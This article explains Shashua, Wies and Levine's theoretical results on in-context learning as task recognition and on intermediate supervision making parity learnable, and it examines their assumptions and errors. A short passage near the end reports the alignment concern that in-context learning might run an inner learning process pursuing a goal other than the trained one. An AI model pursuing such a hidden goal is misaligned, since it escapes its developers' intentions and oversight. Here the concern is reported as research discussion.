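# Amnon Shashua's theoretical work on in-context learning and sub-task decomposition in language models

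## The two papers and the ideas they build on

Amnon Shashua is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the head of Mobileye, which builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems. He wrote two theoretical papers on how language models learn with Noam Wies and Yoav Levine, also of the Hebrew University. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* proves that some tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn from questions and answers alone become learnable when the training data also show the intermediate steps. It was released as a preprint in April 2022 and presented in 2023 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* proves that a language model with fixed weights can use examples in its prompt to identify which of the tasks it encountered in training it should perform. It was released as a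 preprint in March 2023 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year.

Both papers are about extra text that helps a model reach an answer. The 2022 paper looks at worked steps in the training data, and the 2023 paper looks at worked examples that the user supplies after training.

### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and pretraining is the long first phase of training on general text. The 2022 paper treats such a model as a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes a string of symbols and produces further symbols one at a time, each depending on those before it.

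Suppose the model is learning to solve problems such as "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left?" The same training example can take two forms.

| Kind of training | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end learning | The baker problem | 27 |
| Intermediate supervision | The baker problem | 6 × 12 = 72; 72 − 45 = 27; answer: 27 |

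In end-to-end learning, a model trains only on inputs and final answers. With intermediate supervision, the training data also include the correct result of each sub-task. In both cases the model receives only the problem at test time, so a model trained with intermediate supervision has to produce the steps itself. The steps a language model writes before its final answer are called its chain of thought. The term refers only to the model's output, so a model can write a chain of thought without having trained on correct ones.

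In in-context learning, the user puts a few solved problems into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020 made the technique famous by showing that performance on many tasks rose with the number of examples in the prompt. This is surprising because a string of solved problems looks little like the text on which the model trained. Wies and colleagues start from the idea that pretraining text is itself a mixture of tasks. One passage translates a sentence and another reviews a film, for example. The task that produced a passage is called a latent task because the text doesn't label it.

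Both papers also use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning as their standard of success. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error come within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, the learner's error must be no more than one percentage point above that of the best possible predictor for at least 95% of random draws of training data. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to meet this standard.

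Whether a task is feasible depends on how fast the resources it needs grow with the size of the input. Growth is polynomial if it follows a fixed power of the input size, such as its square, and exponential if the resources needed double with each added bit. When the input grows from 30 bits to 60, the resources needed increase fourfold under squared growth and about a billionfold under doubling.

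*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) deals with the number of examples needed for learning, not the computing time. Earlier work had shown that end-to-end learning needs a number of examples that grows at most linearly with the number of symbols the model generates. The 2026 paper proves that with chains of thought to train on, the number need not grow with that length at all, as long as the rule for producing each next symbol comes from a class of limited complexity. The gap in the 2022 paper is much larger and concerns computing time, since its negative result rules out every learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

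### Language models in 2022

When Wies, Levine and Shashua wrote the first paper, large language models produced fluent text but often failed at questions that took several steps. Their opening example is StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, built so that the wording does not reveal the steps. To answer the question in the title, a reader has to think to ask when Aristotle lived, when the laptop was invented and which came first. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, got 61% right after seeing five examples, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). People got about 87% right. A version of Gopher with 7.1 billion weights had scored 57%, so a model about forty times larger gained only four points.

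That comparison is not entirely fair, because the people were Geva and colleagues themselves, who answered 100 of the questions with access to Wikipedia. Always giving the more common answer scores 53.9% on the benchmark's test set. Geva and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on the questions and gave it different kinds of help. It scored 63.6% unaided and 70.7% when given the right Wikipedia paragraphs. When they also supplied a human breakdown of the question and had a second model answer the sub-questions, the score was 72.0%. For that model, at least, most of the gain came from supplying the facts and very little from supplying the steps. StrategyQA is therefore rather weak evidence that models failed because they could not put steps together.

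Addition is a better test because it doesn't require facts from Wikipedia. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models learned to write the total straight away, while others learned to write out the schoolbook method first, in a stretch of text that the paper calls a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, these models would add 9 and 7, put down 6 and carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carried 1. According to Wies and colleagues, the scratchpad raised accuracy on eight-digit sums from about 35% to over 99%. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily as they got larger.

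Two further results in the same paper show limits to the scratchpad's benefits. Nye and colleagues retrained models that had learned with the scratchpad to answer directly, and these did no better than models that had never seen a worked step. The extra information in the training data was not enough, and the model also had to write out the steps when answering. The 2022 theorem covers a learner that both trains on the steps and writes them out. The other result concerns predicting the output of short Python programs. With only 374 programming tasks to train on, models that wrote out every step of the execution solved 5% of the test tasks, while models that answered directly solved 10%. After some 17,000 machine-written programs were added, models that wrote out the steps solved 17% and models that answered directly solved 5%. Writing out steps gives a model more to get wrong, and in this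 experiment it helped only once there was enough data to learn the steps properly.

All this is now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) lists among the recent feats of AI models a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But the models are still uneven. On questions that most people find easy, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but only 85.8% when they had to get every repetition and every close variant right.

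### A safety argument for cars

Shashua's interest in breaking tasks into parts predates these language models and comes from work on autonomous driving. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) compared two ways to build a self-driving system. An end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera and radar signals directly into steering and acceleration. A decomposed system has separate modules that find vehicles, find lanes and decide how to respond. Both men listed Mobileye as their affiliation and gave autonomous driving as their reason for caring about extremely low failure rates.

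The argument begins with how much testing a finished system needs. If a system fails on a fraction ε of inputs, an observer has to watch about 1/ε inputs to expect one failure. With fewer, the observer can't distinguish it from a system that fails twice as often. This much testing is unavoidable for an end-to-end system, and ε is tiny for a car that must run safely for years, so the number of inputs required is very large.

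Now suppose that a particular accident requires several things to go wrong at once: another car is in a dangerous position, the camera module misses it and the radar module misses it too. Call these events z₁ to z_T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that they are nearly independent, meaning that the earlier events make the next one at most c times likelier than it is in general. The chance of the accident is then at most

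c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

With three events of probability one in a million each and c = 1.1, this comes to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The tester only has to establish the one-in-a-million figures. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would do that with 95% confidence. Establishing the combined failure rate by testing the whole system would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. Each further safeguard multiplies the bound by another tiny factor but hardly adds to the data needed, so the gap between the two methods grows exponentially.

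The strength of this result depends almost entirely on the assumption about c. If a snowstorm blinds camera and radar together, so that c is 1,000 instead of 1.1, the bound rises to 10⁻⁹, nearly a billion times weaker. Measuring c directly would mean observing joint failures, which are too rare to observe. The paper argues from common sense that a car right in front is easier to detect than one at the edge of the picture, so a dangerous position should make a miss less likely. That is plausible for this pair of events but does not apply to two sensors in bad weather. The bound for the complete car also contains a term for accidents that happen even though every module works, such as a burst tyre, and the paper assumes that term is close to zero.

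A second limit matters more for what came later. The abstract refers to the number of training examples, but the proof is about validation, which means checking a system that already exists. The proof does not show that any learner trains successfully on decomposed data.

### Training that gets no signal

Neural networks learn by following a gradient. At each update, the training algorithm computes how the error would respond to small changes in the weights, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) asked whether this still works when a task has several parts and only the final answer is labeled.

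Their test used small black-and-white pictures, each containing one straight line that slopes up or down. The network received k pictures at a time and had to say whether the number of downward lines was even or odd. One part of the network scored each picture, and another part combined the scores. In the end-to-end version, the network learned only from the even-or-odd answer. In the decomposed version, the first part also learned from the correct slope of each line. The decomposed version reached a good solution within 2,500 updates for every number of pictures tested. The end-to-end version, given 20,000 updates, succeeded with one or two pictures but made no progress with three.

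This is because one wrong slope is enough to flip the final answer. If the network is still guessing at two of the three slopes, getting better at the third does not improve that answer, so the error hardly responds to a small improvement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analysed an idealised version of the task, in which each of the k pictures is a list of d random numbers. They proved that the amount the gradient varies with the slope rule the network is supposed to discover shrinks at least as fast as (√(k log d / d))^k, up to constant factors. For pictures of 784 pixels, this expression falls from 0.09 with one picture to 0.004 with three. They also estimated the ratio of the useful part of the gradient to its random noise in the real networks. With three or more pictures, the ratio was so small that noise, including the computer's rounding errors, could hide the signal completely.

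Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio had earlier argued that networks need supervision on intermediate steps to avoid bad local minima, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. According to the 2017 analysis, the problem is instead that the gradient carries almost no information about which way to adjust the network.

Wies and colleagues class both earlier papers as negative results because they prove that learning goes badly without decomposition. This is a little unfair to the 2017 paper, whose decomposed networks did learn. But that was in an experiment on one toy problem, and the accompanying theory showed only that intermediate labels make the gradient more informative. Nobody had proved that a network given such labels would finish learning in a polynomial number of updates. The 2022 paper proves this for a simple sequence-to-sequence model,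 first on an even-or-odd task much like the one with the pictures and then for every task that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided that the training data show enough of the steps.

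## How a frozen model picks out a task from examples in its prompt

In early 2023 in-context learning still had no formal definition, so Wies and colleagues begin by supplying one.

A training algorithm first fits a model to n pieces of pretraining text, and then the weights are frozen. The user draws k solved examples at random from some task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, joins them with newlines and adds an unsolved one. The model's answer is the label it gives the highest probability as a continuation. A collection of tasks is in-context learnable if, for large enough n and k, this single frozen model meets the PAC standard on every task, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is within ε of the best possible. The best possible error rate may be above zero, because some reviews are ambiguous.

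### Pretraining text as a mixture

The paper defines latent tasks precisely by assuming that each passage of pretraining text is generated in two steps. First, a task is drawn at random, with some tasks more likely than others. Then each token (a word or piece of a word) is drawn according to that task's next-token probabilities. A solved example in a prompt is a string from the same source, with its last token treated as the label.

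The proof needs four assumptions about this mixture:

- Pretraining succeeds. With enough text, the model's probability for the next token comes as close as desired to the true one, after any string whatsoever.
- Within a task, text on either side of a newline is nearly independent. What comes before the newline can change the probability of what comes after it by a factor of at most 1/c₁. Full independence means c₁ = 1.
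- No token is ever too improbable. Every task gives every token a probability above c₂ in every context. Otherwise an oddly formatted prompt could have probability zero, and the model's prediction would be meaningless.
- No task is too rare. Each has a probability of at least c₃ of being the one that chance picks.

### How the evidence adds up

The examples in the prompt change how much each task counts in the prediction. By Bayes' rule, a task's weight after the prompt is proportional to its share of the pretraining text times the probability of the prompt under that task. If the examples are independent, the probability of the prompt is the product of the probabilities of the examples. Each new example therefore multiplies the odds of the true task against a rival by the ratio of the example's probabilities under the two tasks.

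The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the typical size of that factor. It is the average, over examples drawn from the true task, of

log [P_true(example) / P_rival(example)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 1.5 nats means that an example typically multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

Take a task that makes up 1% of the pretraining text, and suppose that each example carries 1.5 nats of evidence against everything else. Its weight then grows like this:

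| Examples in the prompt | Weight of the true task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% |

After five examples, the model predicts almost as it would if the true task were the only one. The table only illustrates the mechanism, and the constants in the theorem are far less favourable.

They are worse because the proof has to allow for two complications. Examples joined by newlines are not ordinary text, and the joins distort the probabilities. The proof bounds this distortion, together with the effect of any wrong labels, at 4 log(1/(c₁c₂)) nats per example. The particular examples in a prompt may also favour a rival by bad luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, shows that with enough examples bad luck uses up at most half of the evidence. Putting the two together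 gives, for each rival,

P_rival(prompt) / P_true(prompt) < exp(−(k/2) × (KL − 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)))).

The factor rises from 4 to 8 because only half of the evidence is left to outweigh the distortion. If the KL divergence exceeds this threshold, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as the user adds examples.

The frozen model only approximates the true mixture, so the last step accounts for its errors. Small errors in the model's probabilities don't change which label ranks first when the best label leads by a wide margin. When the margin is narrow, the model may pick the wrong label, but this adds little to the error rate. For example, if two labels have probabilities of 51% and 49%, choosing the less likely one adds only two percentage points.

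### Are the assumptions mild?

Wies and colleagues' description of their assumptions as mild is hard to accept. The main theorem requires the best label's probability to exceed every other label's by at least 4(1 − c₁²). This difference can't exceed 1, so c₁ must be at least about 0.87. The text before a newline may therefore change the probability of the text after it by no more than about 15%. In real writing, though, a surname in one paragraph makes the same surname many times more likely in the next. Even at c₁ = 0.95, the best label needs a lead of 39 percentage points.

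If writing about that particular person counts as its own task, its rarity does little to raise the number of examples needed, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/c₃. But tasks defined this narrowly resemble one another, and the theorem requires tasks to be very different. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ has to be below 1/50,000, since the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1. The threshold for that difference is then at least 8 log(50,000), or about 87 nats per example. The typical example would have to be more than 10³⁷ times as likely under the true task as under any rival. Longer examples make this easier, because each token adds evidence.

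The number of examples is also far from practice. For examples of T tokens, the appendix requires k to be more than

16 T² log(1/δ) log²(1/c₂) / KL².

With 100-token examples, a divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5,600 examples, or 560,000 tokens of prompt. People commonly use fewer than twenty examples. The bound is so high because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the widest range over which the evidence from one example could vary, here about −1,080 to +1,080 nats. The true requirement could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't explain why a handful of examples is enough.

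The proof assumes that the pretrained model predicts accurately after every possible string. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a model can predict ordinary text very well and still be badly wrong about strings that almost never occur in training, such as a row of solved examples. The proof therefore assumes part of what a theory of in-context learning needs to explain. According to *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research*, Zhang and colleagues also criticised the paper in 2023 for unrealistic assumptions about pretrained models.

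The published definition also doesn't match the theorem. Under the definition, learning is efficient only if both the amount of pretraining text and the number of prompt examples grow polynomially in log(1/ε). The pretraining assumption guarantees only growth that is polynomial in 1/ε, so the theorem does not establish efficiency in the published sense. The difference is large, since cutting ε from 10% to 0.1% triples log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by a hundred. In the March 2023 version, Wies and colleagues required only polynomial growth in 1/ε, which matches the theorem. Both versions of the main theorem also omit the factor of 8 in the KL threshold, although the proof depends on it. These look like slips in the write-up, and they don't affect the argument about prompt examples.

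In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) analysed text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators driven by an unseen state that changes at random from token to token. They assumed that the language model fits this text exactly, and their guarantee holds only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Wies and colleagues improve on this result by allowing for imperfect pretraining, covering a much broader class of mixtures and showing that a finite number of examples is enough.

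Wies and colleagues ran no experiments, but Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text from five latent tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. Networks trained on only one task gained nothing from examples, and networks trained on all five failed when the prompt came from a new task. The task-recognition account predicts both of these failures. Reordering the same four examples could also change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Neither theory explains this effect, which Wies and colleagues list as an open question.

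### Why random labels do little harm

The 2023 theorem holds even if the labels in the prompt are random. A label is a single token with a probability between c₂ and 1, so swapping it changes the probability of an example by a factor of at most 1/c₂. The theorem's threshold for the divergence between two tasks, 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)), already allows for this. For the same reason, labels can contribute at most log(1/c₂) nats to that divergence, so at least seven eighths of the evidence must come from the inputs whenever the theorem applies. If the inputs are reviews, for example, the model can identify the task as judging reviews from the reviews alone, and it already learned how to do that in pretraining.

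Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had found much the same in real models. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered it more, typically by 3 to 16 points. When the models predicted labels directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. The examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs and possible answers looked like. Performance also barely improved beyond eight examples, which makes sense if the model only has to recognise the task. In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Sewon Min said that real learning requires changes to the weights, and that prompts mainly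 locate abilities the model already has.

One exception was GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. In a footnote to the published paper, Wies and colleagues write that labels should matter when they are the main difference between two tasks. This fits the mechanism, but their theorem doesn't cover such tasks. If two tasks share their inputs and differ only in a one-token label, their divergence is at most log(1/c₂), which is always below the theorem's threshold.

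### When a model follows the wrong labels

Unlike random labels, consistently reversed labels give a model a rule to learn: every good review is labeled "negative" and every bad one "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 such examples per label and scored their answers against the correct labels. A model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual score, while one that followed it perfectly would fall far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had largely adopted the new rule. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

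Larger models also did better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which forces a model to work out the rule from the examples. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion.

These results rule out the simple claim that labels don't matter. They are less of a problem for the mixture idea, since reversed labelling may itself be a rare latent task. Suppose it accounts for one in a million of the relevant passages, and that the usual label has a probability of 90% under the ordinary rule and 10% under the reversed one. Each example that follows the reversed rule then adds, on average, about 1.76 nats of evidence for it. Eight examples bring the reversed rule to roughly even odds, and ten bring it to about 98%. However, one can imagine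 a rare latent task for any new rule a model picks up, so this explanation is very hard to refute unless somebody can check whether the task was in the pretraining text.

The theory from Wies and colleagues also does not account for model size. Two models that predict pretraining text equally well should respond to a prompt in the same way. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a separate theoretical explanation for the effect of size: smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features of the input, while larger ones pick up more features and are therefore more easily affected by noise in the examples.

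Training matters as well as size. Lu and colleagues found that PaLM's accuracy could fall to 31% with reversed labels, while versions with further training to follow instructions never fell below chance. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found something similar in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights. It judged the sentiment of film reviews with 92.5% and 93.7% accuracy on two datasets after eight correctly labelled examples, and with 47.4% and 48.4% accuracy after eight with reversed labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot reverse their labels, but accuracy was still falling as the number of examples rose from one to eight, so more examples might have completed the switch.

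*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result for some small models. It compares transformers, the standard design for language models, with state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text, and with hybrids of the two. All of them learned reversed labels from examples, including two models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. The transformers improved most as the number of examples rose. The tasks and scoring differ from Krishna Kumar's, but it now looks unlikely that models need a fixed minimum size to learn a reversed rule.

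The speed of the switch supports the Bayesian account. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a belief-updating formula to predict how much probability a model assigns to reversed labels. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. The model needed many more examples to adopt reversed labels than to adopt a persona, as expected if it initially gives the reversed rule very little weight.

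### Recognising a task and learning one

Other researchers have looked for the two processes inside the network. Pan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that in-context learning combines task recognition, which they define as identifying the possible labels, with task learning, or working out which inputs go with which labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced these to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group of heads pushes the network's internal state towards the possible labels, and another turns it towards the correct one. The two groups overlap little, and the researchers could disrupt either function separately.

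This doesn't contradict Wies and colleagues, because they use a broader idea of recognition. For them, a latent task includes the rule that connects inputs to labels, so a model that uses the labels to choose between two familiar rules is still recognising a task. A rule that was never in the pretraining text is a harder case for their account.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested open-weight models on new meanings defined in the prompt. The models encoded these meanings internally but had trouble applying them, even in simple tasks. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. The general type of task was detectable in the model's internal state throughout the prompt, but a representation that could make another copy of the model perform the task appeared only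 at certain tokens. Recognising a task is therefore not enough to carry it out, but the 2023 theory doesn't distinguish between the two.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests learning from context on a larger scale, with 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge designed to be absent from pretraining. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original evaluation, solved 23.7% of them, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Although the score was low, the model did use some new information, possibly by combining familiar skills. A theory in which the model chooses one task from a fixed list doesn't describe that process. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn tasks from outside the pretraining text and leave extending the theory to future work. They also note that real pretraining data are noisy and not the perfect mixture of tasks they assume.

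### Use in alignment research

The same group's 2023 paper *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* also treats a language model as a mixture, applying the idea to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. *In-Context Learning*, a survey for alignment researchers, finds no agreement on how in-context learning works and cites Anwar and colleagues, who in 2024 called it a foundational challenge for the safety of language models.

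*A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* argues that task recognition would be more reassuring than the main alternative, in which a model runs something like gradient descent internally while it reads the prompt. That inner learning process might pursue a different goal from the one the model was trained on, and developers would have to align it too. The danger is smaller if the prompt only selects among things learned in training. The two explanations are not entirely separate, since the review also notes that gradient descent can be interpreted as a form of Bayesian inference. A commenter objected that examples could shift a model towards an unfamiliar role, which it would then have to assemble from things it knows. The review's author agreed that inferring that a model has seen every task before was too extreme, and softened the wording.

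## How supervised intermediate steps make parity learnable

The 2023 theorem assumes that pretraining has succeeded. The 2022 paper examines when training can succeed at all, with the task of bit-subset parity as its main example.

The learner reads d random bits and has to say whether a certain half of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. The half is the same for every input, but the learner isn't told which bits are in it. For example, suppose there are eight bits and the relevant positions are 1, 3, 6 and 8. The input 10100100 has 1, 1, 1 and 0 in those positions, so the answer is "odd". As with the sloping lines of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, partial knowledge doesn't help. A learner that has found three of the four positions still gets only half the answers right.

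Wies and colleagues break the task into comparisons of two symbols. They pair up the relevant bits in order, take the parity of each pair, pair up the results and continue until one parity is left. The steps form a binary tree, and for simplicity d/2 is a power of two. In the example, positions 1 and 3 contain two 1s (even), positions 6 and 8 contain one (odd), and even plus odd gives odd. The training sequence puts these results after the input:

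| Position | 1–8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning | The input | Bits 1 and 3: even | Bits 6 and 8: odd | Final answer: odd |

In the intermediate steps, 1 stands for even and 0 for odd. With this code, every step in the tree follows the same rule, giving 1 if its two input symbols match and 0 if they differ. The learner only has to find out which two symbols to compare.

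Supervising the intermediate steps makes the search for the right subset of bits far smaller. With 32 input bits, there are 601,080,390 possible subsets of 16 bits. With supervised steps, the first step is a choice among 496 pairs of input bits, and the last is a choice among 1,035 pairs of earlier symbols. However, whoever writes the training data must already know the subset.

### The learner

The proof is about an Elman network, a simple recurrent design from 1990 that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory:

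h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + A e_t), f_t = Bᵀ h_t.

Here e_t encodes the current symbol as (1, 0) for a 0 and (0, 1) for a 1. The memory h_t is a list of m numbers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sign of f_t is the network's prediction of the next symbol. Training changes only the matrix W, which carries the memory from one position to the next. A, B and the initial memory keep their random starting values.

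The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a single randomly drawn example. Only the intermediate steps and the final answer count towards the error, because the input bits are random and cannot be predicted. During training, the network reads the correct earlier steps instead of its own predictions, a method called teacher forcing. At test time, it reads the steps it has generated itself.

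### From single steps to the final answer

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) describes a known weakness of teacher forcing called exposure bias, in which the model may not handle its own errors because it never had to during training.

Wies and colleagues get round this with a short lemma. Suppose that on some input the network would get every step right when given the correct earlier steps. Then its own steps are the correct ones, and it makes no difference which it reads. So the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong under teacher forcing. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which gives

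final error ≤ sum of the step errors.

At 128 bits the tree has 63 steps, so an error rate of about 0.016% per step guarantees a final error rate of at most 1%. For parity this bound is nearly tight, because one wrong step flips the final answer unless another error flips it back. If each step instead went wrong independently 1% of the time, the final answer would be wrong on about 36% of inputs.

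### Why a single step is easy to learn

The lemma reduces the problem to learning the individual steps, each of which depends on only two earlier symbols. The proof then expresses the matching rule as a polynomial in z, the number of 0s among the two symbols divided by √2. The polynomial has to be positive when the symbols match and negative when they differ. A straight line can't be positive at both ends and negative in the middle, but the parabola 4z² − 4√2z + 1 is.

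| The two symbols | z | 4z² − 4√2z + 1 | Polynomial printed in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | 1/√2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Both 0 | √2 | 1 | 3 |

The last column is for (9/2)z² − (7/√2)z + 1, which Wies and colleagues obtained by making an arithmetic error while simplifying. The error is harmless because only the sign matters, and the signs are correct.

The proof must still show that the network can learn such functions. Earlier theorems about recurrent networks covered only sums in which each term depends on one position, and such a sum cannot determine whether two symbols match. It would have to be positive for 00 and 11 and negative for 01 and 10, but the totals for 00 and 11 add up to the same number as those for 01 and 10. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the results to functions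 that combine N positions, which may be far apart as long as N is small.

Their proof relies on very wide networks. When the width m is huge, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and for changes this small the output depends almost linearly on the weights. Training then behaves much like fitting a linear model, which gradient descent does reliably. Wang and colleagues show that for simple target functions a good solution lies close to the random starting point. They also remark that the theorem extends to a label at every position, which a sequence of supervised steps requires.

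### How large the guarantee is

Together, these parts show that the network learns bit-subset parity with numbers of examples and updates that are polynomial in d. The guarantee covers the average error across all the networks produced during training, not the error of the final network.

The main text leaves the size of the polynomial vague, but the appendix has a formula for it. Learning a step has a complexity φ that grows, up to constants and logarithms, like

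T^(16 + 3N + degree),

where T is the length of the sequence that the network reads, or 3d/2 − 2. With N = 2 and a polynomial of degree 2, φ grows like T^24. (The main text gives it as O(d), which doesn't agree.) The number of updates has to exceed roughly (φ/ε)², so it grows like T^48.

For the 8-bit example, T is 10, and the theorem requires roughly 10⁴⁸ updates before any constants or the division by ε². One version of the proof also needs the width m to exceed the number of updates to the power 4.5, which means a memory of about 10²¹⁶ numbers. These figures are so large partly because Wies and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n after n updates, although the theorem by Wang and colleagues gives the faster rate 1/n. The faster rate would reduce the number of updates to about 10²⁴, which is still absurd for a problem with 256 possible inputs. So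 the theorem establishes that the computation required is polynomial, but it is of no use for estimating how long training takes.

Without the intermediate steps, the final answer depends on d/2 bits at once, so N is d/2 and the exponent in the formula grows with the input. The guarantee then becomes exponential and is no longer useful, but proving that learning fails without the steps requires a separate argument.

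### Why the answer alone gives no direction

The negative proof follows the 2017 analysis by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and begins with the fact that two different parities are uncorrelated. Some bit belongs to only one of their subsets, and flipping it changes one parity but not the other, so the two agree on exactly half of all inputs.

Now consider the gradient, averaged over all inputs. For squared error it is the average of

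(prediction − correct answer) × (how the prediction responds to the weights).

Only the correct answer depends on the hidden subset, so the subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between that answer and the response. A response can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated parities at once. Its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own average square, much as the squared sides of a box add up to the square of its diagonal. If G² bounds that average square and there are |H| candidate subsets, the gradient's variance from one candidate to another is at most

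G² / |H|.

There are 70 candidate subsets at 8 bits and about 600 million at 32. The part of the gradient that depends on the subset therefore has a typical size of at most 12% of G at 8 bits, 0.004% of G at 32 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of G at 128. Making the network wider or deeper doesn't help unless its gradients become exponentially large.

Wies and colleagues use a theorem that Ohad Shamir published in 2018 to show that this makes learning fail. Suppose that the training algorithm receives each gradient with a small error, which may be larger than the part of the gradient that depends on the subset. The algorithm could then receive the same gradients for nearly every candidate subset and finish with the same predictor, which can match at most one subset and is right half the time on every other. By the theorem, the error rate stays close to 50% for nearly all subsets unless the number of updates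 is exponential in d.

The published constants are slightly too strong. The appendix gives the number of candidate subsets as on the order of e^d, but only 2^d subsets exist. The correct count still grows exponentially, so the conclusion holds with smaller exponents.

More importantly, Kim and Suzuki point out that the result holds only when the gradient errors are of certain adversarial kinds, as if chosen to hide the subset, although Wies and colleagues state it for any inexact gradient. Rounding errors in a computer are not of this kind. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, have since proved a version with ordinary random noise. Their result also holds for every sufficiently large subset, while the older one covers only most of them. However, it is limited to networks with one hidden layer, a standard random initialization and a particular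 measure of error.

The paper's main positive theorem uses one example per update, while its negative theorem uses the average over all inputs, so on their own they would concern different algorithms. An appendix makes the comparison fair in this respect by repeating the positive proof for averaged, inexact gradients. With the intermediate steps supplied, training tolerates gradient errors that shrink only polynomially with d, whereas without them exponentially small errors can be enough to stop it.

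### Methods that do learn parity

Parity is not a hard problem in general, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. If sᵢ is 1 when position i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise, the input 10100100 with the answer "odd" means that s₁ + s₃ + s₆ is odd. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset from a number of examples proportional to d, in about d³ operations. For 32-bit inputs, slightly more than 32 examples are usually enough.

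Elimination works only if the answers are free of errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman explain in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that elimination adds many examples together, so their errors add up too. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the sum of ten of them is correct only 50.05% of the time. Their method for noisy parity takes slightly less than exponential time.

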